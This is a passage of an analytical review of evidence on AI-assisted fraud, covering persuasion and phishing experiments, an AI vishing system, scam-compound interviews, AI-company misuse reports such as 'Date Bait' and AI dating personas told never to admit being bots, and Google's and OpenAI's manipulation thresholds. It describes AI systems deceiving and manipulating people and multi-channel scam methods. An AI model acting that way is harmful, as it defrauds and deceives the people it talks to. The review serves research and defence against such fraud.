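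This is good evidence that AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time rather than from special insight into people. But the restriction changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims mattered most. It fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the restriction. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation between group averages, and longer messages contain more of almost everything, but claims did predict persuasion better than word counts.

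Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. In an earlier study of 76,977 people and 19 models, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would not deter a fraudster.

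However, the advantage may shrink on the phone. At an ordinary speaking pace, a caller would need about two minutes to say 294 words, and few people would listen that long without interrupting.

### Raising real money

The fourth experiment measured donations, which are closer to compliance than opinions are. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

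Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, which is the basis for the claim that AI was over three times as effective. That ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between AI and canvassers is more reliable, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. AI increased the share of people who donated by 6 percentage points, and those who donated also gave more.

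If the canvassers usually persuade people by talking, as most canvassers do, they were working in an unfamiliar way. The money was also a small sum that participants had just earned from the study. Giving 50 pence of it to a famous charity does not show that someone would send their savings to a stranger.

It is also unclear whether the quantity of information explains the donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and those that changed attitudes most were not the most effective at changing behaviour. In a follow-up study, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85) but not with behaviour (−0.16). Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds and the worst for getting people to act.

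Hackenburg and colleagues knew of this result, and told the AI in the donation study to focus on what a donation would achieve. They did not repeat the donation study with short, slow messages, so an AI limited to human speed might still beat canvassers at raising money, even though it only tied with debaters at changing opinions.

### Differences between models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about the US minimum wage and about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, they always argued against the participant's existing view.

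| Model | Shift in the share of people taking the model's side (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

These averages over both topics have wide margins of error, but the order was the same for each topic. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, Claude's lead over Grok (16.7 points to 10.7) is unlikely to be due to chance.

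Instructions made at least as much difference as the choice of model. When the researchers told GPT-5 to rely on information, its effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Claude's rose from 17.4 to 20.3. A company that tested both models with a single set of instructions could easily misjudge which was more persuasive.

In these conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers had no clear relationship with attitude change, which is some evidence against the idea that more facts always persuade better. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, was strongly associated with attitude change. Both findings are correlations, and a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone whose attitude is already changing.

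Chen and colleagues also found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots shifted support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words and answered objections, so some of the difference may be due to the extra attention.

### When nobody has to listen

All these participants had agreed to the conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that arrangement. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots covertly argued against their users' views of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used a normal chatbot and then had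 one openly persuasive conversation.

The single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks did (0.034). On a yes-or-no question, the shifts were roughly 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The eight weeks had less effect partly because basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added prompts about the economy, the chatbot never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes shifted by only about 0.06 standard deviations, so the passing mentions themselves must have had little effect.

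A fraudster can raise the subject with a text about a stolen payment, which gives the target a reason to talk about it at once. The study is more relevant to the earlier step of getting the target to reply, which paid experiments skip. Most of the phone calls in the Arizona experiment reached voicemail, and even an AI that persuades nearly everyone who talks to it for 14 minutes would fail with people who never reply.

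### A week of messages

Romance-baiting depends on a relationship that a 14-minute conversation cannot imitate. The closest experiment is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which also draws on interviews with people from scam compounds. The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a human and the other was an AI, but the volunteers believed that both were human.

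Both partners followed a plan the researchers based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

Twenty-two people completed the study. Overall, they trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and a feeling of connection (p = 0.020). They also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.076). When asked to install the app, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human.

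Those percentages represent 10 people who installed the AI's app and 4 who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but every participant had both partners, so significance depends on how many people installed both apps. By the usual exact test for paired answers, the difference is significant (p = 0.03) only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If even one of them refused the AI's, p rises to 0.07.

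The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, and did so for different reasons. Some people who would never install a game might well try a work tool, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of trust. Half the volunteers should have received the game from the AI and the tool from the human.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out because of the time involved or a lack of interest. Each dropout removed one human and one AI conversation, so the dropouts distort the comparison less than they would if each person had only one partner. They still affect the rates themselves, which would be 31% and 13% if all ten would have refused both apps. People who stay for a week of daily chatting with strangers are probably also more open to this kind of approach than people who leave.

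The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who sent messages as part of their normal work. The researchers acknowledge that practised fraudsters would probably do better than 18%, so the study cannot show that AI outperforms real scammers.

The volunteers sent roughly 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so they may have trusted it more because they talked to it more. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of conversational skill, but constant availability is itself an advantage in fraud, because a scam worker managing dozens of conversations cannot give each target that much attention.

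When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, and several had indeed felt doubts during the week and dismissed them. Still, people who had noticed nothing would have guessed right only about half the time. The study also had no group who knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, so it cannot show how much of the trust depended on the deception.

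People may not discover within a week that a partner is misleading them, and more time alone might not help. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For some, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon became wary, and a consistently wrong adviser then persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently right one. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the right one 38%, which was not a reliable difference.

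Victims of investment fraud are arguably worse off than the group without feedback, because the fake profits suggest that the advice was good.

### AI-written phishing emails

Researchers first tested whether AI could write phishing emails that people would click on. In Fred Heiding's *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported that AI's emails now worked as well as those written by people.

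| Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

The 101 participants were mostly students and other people around universities, who had signed up to receive what they thought would be targeted marketing. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and human experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. AI's rate was higher than in 2023 and the human experts' rate was much lower, so AI caught up only partly because it improved.

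The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI researched each person online and wrote to them individually. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI's writing from the effect of its research. The AI may have written as well as the experts and gained nothing from the research, or it may have written less well and made up the difference with it.

A larger test gives better evidence that AI can match professionals. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes the test, which sent about 9,000 university employees messages from inside the organisation. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), the AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals.

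Click rates vary a lot between audiences, as they do for phishing in general. In *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a 2025 Reuters investigation with Heiding, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails written by chatbots. Nobody clicked on the ones from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but a dozen clicks in total are too few to rank the chatbots.

Later work has looked more closely at personal details, which AI makes easy to add. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails with four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each added level made the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click. Details that fitted someone's job helped, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The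 participants knew every email was fake, so the study measured judgements of plausibility rather than click rates.

### AI phone calls

For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a system that could hold a phone conversation by itself. They asked 240 people to each play a secretary at an invented company and gave them made-up information, some of it confidential. Each person took three calls without knowing that an AI was making them. In one call, the AI tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's phone number.

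The system got the information from 124 people (52%). It succeeded with 77% of the 60 people who had received no warning and 33% of the 60 who had received the strongest one, which said that the company had already been a victim of such calls. Warnings also reduced compliance in Bullée's phone experiment, but they did not come close to stopping it in either experiment.

These rates are weak evidence of how often such calls would work in real life. The secretaries were protecting invented data, they had nothing to lose, and their job in the exercise was to help callers. Only 240 of the 1,099 people who started the study produced usable results. The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether the AI was better or worse than a person. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that studies of this kind mostly measure whether the attack succeeds, not how people judge whether a voice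 is authentic.

Of the 116 people who did not give up the information, 48 never refused. They offered to pass the call to a colleague or asked the caller to email the company's address, and the system hung up. Moving the request to a channel they chose is a useful defence because it stopped the attack without requiring them to decide whether the caller was honest.

Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded slightly less often, and suggest that the extra time gives people more chance to notice something wrong. But the system ended the call once the person complied, so people who complied at once had short calls, which may partly explain the result.

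### Whether persuaders need to understand their targets

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that persuasion can often succeed without theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants and fears. A good human fraudster seems to use this ability, but AI systems that lack it might not be limited to crude frauds.

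In their game, a target chooses among three policy proposals but lacks some of the facts about them. The persuader knows all the facts and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. To win, the persuader has to mention some facts and leave out others, based on what the target already knows and cares about. The persuader can sometimes see this information and sometimes has to ask for it. The researchers compared humans with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

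| Target | What the persuader knew about the target | o3's success | Humans' success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computer program that chose strictly by the facts | Everything | 65% | 22% |
| The same program | Nothing, unless they asked | 6% | 29% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | Everything | 66% | 35% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | Nothing, unless they asked | 51% | 34% |
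| People with their own values | Everything | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Nothing, unless they asked | 43% | 37% |

When o3 had to find out the program's preferences, it almost always failed. It asked fewer questions than the humans did and revealed about twice as many facts, including ones that hurt its case. It took much the same approach with people, but persuaded them in about half of the role-playing conversations in which it had to ask about their preferences. Moore and colleagues calculated that the role-playing conversations in which persuaders had to ask would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

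People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they cared about and may have been willing to pick the proposal the persuader wanted when two seemed equally good. Cooperating this way was reasonable, since they almost never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made. The game is therefore a poor model of fraud, where what the persuader wants is always bad for the target.

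The samples with human targets were also small. The 94% figure comes from 17 of 18 games, and o3's lead over humans was not statistically significant in either of the rows where persuaders had to ask people questions. The researchers excluded over half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice did not match their stated values. o3's failure against the program could reflect poor planning or trouble with the program's terse replies, so it may be weak evidence about theory of mind, and it may not apply to newer models.

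Even so, the results fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a persuader can succeed by making many claims, without understanding the target well. A mass fraud that tells everyone the same story about a stolen payment needs little more than such claims. Understanding the target probably matters more in a long fraud, where the persuader has to notice doubts the target has not mentioned. The o3 model did best when it received knowledge about the target in advance, and criminals who already hold someone's account details or social media history could supply that knowledge.

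### One channel and little to lose

Nearly all of these experiments used text, and each used one channel at a time. ViKing called people three times, but as three different characters with unrelated requests, so no call supported another. Phishing research has the same gap. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* notes that much of the earlier work covered the messages but not the websites they lead to.

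The persuaders also mostly argued for honest causes or made harmless requests. Participants risked a changed opinion, part of a £1 bonus, a few minutes with a free app or a made-up password they had been given. The experiments are good evidence that AI can handle the conversation in a fraud, the role earlier called the assistant, but weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings. None tests whether agreement between channels makes an AI more convincing.

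AI's main strength in these studies, the number of factual claims it makes, could become a problem in a coordinated campaign. A system that makes 37 claims in one chat has more chances to contradict itself in the next channel than a human who says much less.

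## What scam networks do with AI

The AI systems in these experiments only had to communicate with people the researchers had already found. A scam network also has to find its targets, move them between channels, run fake websites and collect the money. Interviews with insiders, and reports by AI companies that caught scammers using their models, show that AI does much of the writing and translating, while people choose the targets and make most of the demands for money.

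### Inside the compounds

Criminal groups run many romance-baiting scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. They have trafficked many of the workers there and force them to commit fraud. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

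The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

| Stage | What happens to the target | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hook | A stranger makes contact, asks about work, family and investments, and suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app | Low-level workers, who drop people with little money or persistent doubts |
| Line | Frequent messages over weeks or months build affection, and the new friend gradually brings up their success as an investor | Low-level workers with scripts, sometimes several for one target |
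| Sinker | The target joins a fake trading platform, sees early profits, and then faces pressure to invest more and pay invented fees | Senior specialists |

Scammers often let targets withdraw some of their early profits. A cautious target who tests the platform by taking out a small sum will therefore get the money and probably trust the platform more.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. The researchers worked this out from floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by the division's personnel staff.

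Gressel and colleagues argue that a model could take over most of the work done by this 87% of staff because it is scripted and mostly text. That seems right for the messages themselves. But the same workers also judge which targets are worth pursuing, and stand-ins sometimes have to appear on video calls, so 87% is an upper limit on the share of staff a text-only model could replace.

### What the workers use AI for

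From late 2024 the researchers asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers typically pasted in a rough draft or the target's latest messages, then copied the model's reply. They also used it to translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, which let them approach people they could not otherwise have written to.

At least three-quarters of the 34 described language tools of this kind, and at least three-quarters described synthetic media, such as face swaps in a short "verification" call. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as having a model vary the opening messages or help one worker answer several targets at once.

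The 34-out-of-34 result shows that AI was routine in the operations the interviewees knew. But the researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and some may have worked in the same compounds, so the interviews cannot show how common AI was across the industry. They also cannot show whether AI increased the amount of money that targets sent.

The tools have since become more specialised. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, worked with the Associated Press to examine two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One set let a worker manage conversations on 15 messaging platforms from one place, with automated replies and a system for passing a target to another scammer. Contradictions between impostors are a weakness of fraud across several channels, and they are less likely when the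 second impostor can read the whole history. The same set also used AI to analyse workers' behaviour and the mood of targets' replies, probably to check whether workers were meeting their quotas.

### Why people keep the final stage

The insiders said their bosses gave the final stage only to the most skilled staff. It is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. Whoever runs it must improvise, notice changes in the target's mood and answer objections immediately, while managing the fake platform and moving the money.

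Most of the interviewees had handed their targets over before this stage, so they may have known the reasons only second-hand. But the reasons are plausible, and they have more to do with how much money a mistake could lose than with proof that AI would fail. A network that takes small sums from many people has less to lose from a clumsy message, so it would have less reason to keep a specialist in charge.

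Cost was the main obstacle to automating the earlier stages. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through an API, which lets software use the model directly. They gave no figures, and API prices have fallen since.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) gives a later cost estimate. Ten AI models played both the buyers and a seller who offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per simulated payment. A scammer would pay only for the seller's side of each conversation.

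These conversations usually ended within three or four turns, whereas romance-baiting takes weeks. At the same rate, a conversation a thousand times as long would cost about $15, and replacing the messages of a worker who handles 30 targets would cost about $450 for the whole period. The real figure could be several times higher, because a model has to reread earlier messages or summaries of them before each reply. Nobody has published what a trafficked worker costs a compound over the same period, so the two costs can't yet be compared, but the model's price no longer looks like a large barrier.

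However, scam compounds have not emptied. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) describes trafficked workers still defrauding people for up to 19 hours a day. A network that already controls a compound full of workers saves little by replacing them with AI until it has to recruit more or the police raid the compound. If AI does replace them, experts quoted by Fortune (2025) fear that foreign governments will lose interest in the syndicates once fewer of their citizens are at risk of trafficking.

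### "Date Bait", channel by channel

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published several accounts of scam networks it found among its users. The most useful account for understanding multi-channel fraud covers "Date Bait", an operation that very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) follows the operation from the first advert to the last payment. The final column of the table is an inference from that account.

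| Channel | Who or what the target dealt with | What he could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media advert for a dating and escort service | Text from ChatGPT, shown to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining | The advertiser's account, its history and any public comments |
| Chatbot linked from the advert | An AI model posing as a flirtatious receptionist | Only whether its answers made sense |
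| Telegram, a messaging app | A "receptionist", played by workers with ChatGPT and some automated replies | Whether she knew about his earlier conversation |
| Fake dating platform | Profiles of women, and AI-written notices congratulating other "clients" on their prizes | Whether other customers seemed satisfied |
| Messages from a "mentor" | A worker who used ChatGPT to write and translate | Whether the mentor knew about his account and tasks |

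Each move showed the target something new but gave the scammers more control over what he saw. On social media, a stranger could have posted a warning under the advert. On Telegram, nobody else could see the conversation, and on the dating platform, the other customers were fake.

The chatbot sent targets to Telegram with a promo code and a link that recorded where they had come from. A receptionist who recognised the code would seem to the target to confirm that the chatbot belonged to a real business. Like the case number in the invented bank fraud, the code showed only that the chatbot and the receptionist were working together. Embarrassment may also have discouraged targets from asking a friend's opinion, since few people want to explain that they are paying an escort service.

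The mentor then set "tasks", each requiring a larger payment, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. At the end, the scammers invented another fee. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error and promised a larger sum in return. OpenAI converts the demand to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was closer to $1,200. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

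The network used less automation as the target became more valuable. A chatbot handled everyone who clicked on the advert, a mixture of people and software handled those who reached Telegram, and a human mentor pressed them for money. The compounds divided the work in much the same way, with their most skilled people handling the last stage.

### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI divides this and other scams into a "ping", which makes contact, a "zing", which arouses a strong emotion, and a "sting", which takes the money. The three steps resemble hook, line and sinker but also fit faster frauds, since a text about an unpaid bill can make contact and frighten the target in the same sentence.

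The stages can overlap in practice. "Date Bait" was already taking money for tasks during the stage OpenAI calls the zing. Someone who expects a long courtship followed by one suspicious request might therefore not recognise a series of small payments as part of the fraud.

The three words also don't cover how scammers make a scam believable, the subject on which several of OpenAI's cases are most informative. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes texts that invited people to WhatsApp groups with names resembling that of a real investment firm. A newcomer would find about half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written every part and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

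These scammers used a single translation to produce a unanimous group of supposed investors, something for which Asch needed a room full of confederates. They made some of the investors sound less confident than others, which would make the members look more independent. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the operators explained the ban by telling people that a competitor had falsely reported them.

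Another operation, "False Witness", approached people who had already lost money to fraud. It used ChatGPT to create material for at least six fake law firms and to forge bar membership cards and attorney registrations. One website imitated the FBI's complaint centre, and its "file a complaint" button led to an impostor on Telegram. A victim who tried to check the lawyers with the authorities could therefore end up talking to the same scammers. The operation also produced confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

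The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about this scam, so OpenAI is not the only source for its existence. As in most of these cases, the scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that ran several kinds of fraud at once, probably from around Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Some workers used dating profiles to build trust before suggesting investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as police officers and demanded fines for invented crimes, or offered fake winnings from gambling sites. The network used AI to make images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

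One network can thus pose as a lover, an investment expert or a police officer, with matching documents. Warnings that treat romance fraud and investment fraud as separate dangers do not reflect how such a network works. The network's staff also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and attempts to escape.

### Adverts or better writing?

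OpenAI concludes that AI-written content was not the decisive factor in how well these operations did. It thinks how a scam reaches people, such as through targeted adverts or mass texts, plays a significant part in its success, however much AI the scam uses. OpenAI says targeted adverts appeared to be a main reason people engaged with "Date Bait".

The clearest evidence of how much the posting account affects reach comes from political influence operations, not scams. Social media posts that a model had written in the same batch received anything from almost no views to tens of thousands, depending largely on which account posted them. Comparing posts from one batch holds the quality of the writing roughly constant. But view counts don't show whether a scam would make money, because it still has to persuade the people it reaches.

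OpenAI did not observe the "Date Bait" scam both with and without adverts, so no such comparison exists for it. OpenAI says its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams. It also has an interest in finding that its product made little difference.

The number of victims depends on reach multiplied by persuasion, so it is hard to say which matters more. If 10,000 people see an advert, 1% reply and 5% of those pay, the scam has five victims. Doubling the audience gives ten victims, and so does doubling the share of repliers who pay. Reach will look more important whenever scams differ more in their reach than in their writing, which may be increasingly common now that scammers can all use similar models.

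AI can also improve targeting. One operation, very likely based in Nigeria, asked ChatGPT how to use adverts to reach wealthy people in Latin America. Because AI can help with distribution in this way, the two are not rival explanations.

### What an AI company can see

An AI company can see what scammers type into its own product, but usually not what happens afterwards on Telegram or in a bank account. It also misses scammers who use another company's model or run one on their own computers. The scammers it catches may be the careless ones. For example, some "Date Bait" workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

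Estimates of harm are even weaker. OpenAI says that "Date Bait" was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. It bases this on the scammers' own messages, which suggested that they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and some of the targets may not have been defrauded. Some of the amounts in the scammers' daily reports were estimates of what they hoped to extract from each person. The figures in the July 2026 case, hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of dollars, also come from the network's own conversations.

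International bodies have broader data on fraud but less on how scammers use AI. Poppy McPherson of Reuters reported in July 2026 that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put 2025 scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. That estimate covers all scams, with or without AI. UN News (2026) reports that the networks use deepfakes and voice cloning, but doesn't say how often.

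An analyst at Interpol, the international police organisation, was similarly cautious, saying in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) that AI was "likely reshaping" the trade. As an example, she said that the job adverts that lure people into the compounds no longer contain the mistakes that used to give them away.

### How close fraud has come to running itself

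No model planned and ran any of these scams from first contact to payment. Gressel and colleagues heard of networks automating the hook and saw increasing automation early in the line stage, but had no reports of AI running the whole line stage or the entire scam. According to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, UNODC documented "automated fraud", but that could mean anything from bulk-texting software to a chatbot that asks for money.

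Discussions among cybercriminals also suggest gradual change. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, 2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI had caused little serious disruption and had mainly affected areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams. The study deliberately left out organised crime groups, so it is better evidence about small operators than about the compounds. It may also miss some profitable methods, because people who use them have a reason not to post about them.

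The case closest to automated fraud is a network of more than 20 dating apps described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that an app studio in China had advertised the service as fully human while using Claude to write for about three-quarters of the profiles. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 per person.

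No worker had to approve these messages. The studio had instructed the personas never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to follow a fixed sequence of stages in each conversation. Other software generated fake "likes" and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for messages, video calls and following users on social media. Their main purpose was to make the apps seem authentic. AI supplied most of the conversation in this network, and these people made it believable by adding a second channel. A video call is a sensible way to test whether a match exists, but a successful call with one person didn't show whether the other profiles were real.

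The studio made money by selling in-app coins, which users needed to keep sending messages. This is much easier to automate than romance-baiting, because nobody has to persuade users to transfer their savings. People built the apps, set the stages of the conversation and hid the scheme from app stores, so Claude was an assistant in the sense used earlier, although it worked on an enormous scale with little supervision.

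Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so the dating apps do not show what is typical. But they illustrate how little of a deception one company may see. The studio used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to make pictures, so no single provider handled the whole deception.

The same report describes a Russian-speaking hacking group that used AI more like an agent, for espionage. Its AI systems researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and monitored which ones succeeded. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions, though people still selected the targets. The group aimed to steal information, not money. Its AI also had an easier task than a romance scammer, because a phishing email can succeed without a conversation.

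## Existing tests of AI models as manipulators

Reports on misuse, such as Anthropic's account of the dating apps, describe what customers have already done with a model. Developers and academic researchers also run tests to learn in advance how well a model can manipulate people when it tries (its capability) and how readily it does so, whether asked to or on its own initiative (its propensity). A fraudster needs a model that is both able and willing to manipulate.

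### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google introduced a formal threshold for manipulation and new tests that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold as an "exploratory" critical capability level, a level at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if severe harm can reasonably be expected beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

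Most fraud would probably fall below this level. A bank impostor takes one family's savings at a time, so a model would have to contribute to a great many such losses before the harm met Google's definition of severe. In 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which covers significant but less than severe harm. It has no tracked level for manipulation, although it may add more tracked levels later. A model that made ordinary fraud somewhat more profitable could therefore stay below every level in the framework and be subject only to Google's other safety rules.

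The definition also concerns people's interactions with the model itself, so it clearly covers an AI that talks to the target but may not cover one that writes a script for a human caller to read.

Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and sets an "alert threshold" as an early warning that a model may soon reach the level. If a model crosses the threshold, internal and external experts assess it more closely. Google may then adjust the threshold if they find that the model is still far from the level. Before public release, a model that reaches the level needs safeguards that Google judges adequate and a written argument that it is safe.

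When making that judgement, Google may consider whether a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for any one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

Google recommends moderately strong protection against theft for a model at this level. It argues that stronger measures would hold back innovation too much, because manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. This argument applies better to large-scale harm than to individual cases. Banks and police would have time to notice thousands of similar frauds, but a single bank fraud is over within an hour.

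### The studies behind Google's tests

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers first measured each person's attitude to a topic, such as simulated investments or dietary supplements. They randomly assigned people to an AI with explicit instructions to manipulate them, an AI that steered them without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a choice that showed whether their behaviour had changed.

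The researchers scored efficacy by whether the AI changed people's minds. They scored propensity separately, by counting manipulative tactics in the transcripts. Models used the most tactics when told to manipulate. They were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A single manipulation score could mislead, because a model that fails to persuade people to buy a supplement might still persuade them to make an investment.

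These studies do not fully test whether a model reaches Google's threshold, which concerns harm beyond what people could do without generative AI. Human fraudsters can already hold a conversation, so beating a comparison group does not show that AI adds anything to what they can do unless that group talked to a skilled human persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with debaters and canvassers come closer to making this comparison, though for honest causes. King says Google will next study audio, video, images and the ability to act as an agent, all of which matter for fraud across several channels.

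Google applied this kind of testing to Gemini 3 Pro and concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model had not reached the level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, more than to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and includes testing by outsiders. However, its chapter on misuse safeguards has headings for those two dangers and none for manipulation. Google's framework requires tests of safeguards only for models that reach a level, so the heading may be missing simply because Google judged that the model had not reached the level for manipulation.

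### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it rates under its Preparedness Framework. The original 2023 version rated models on persuasion as well as on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and both GPT-4o and o1 received a "medium" rating for persuasion.

Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the company can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to repair. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

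To reach the threshold of $200 billion in damage through fraud, a model would have to roughly double American consumers' fraud losses, even by the FTC's highest estimate for 2024. So OpenAI could believe that its models are very good at defrauding people and still leave persuasion off the list.

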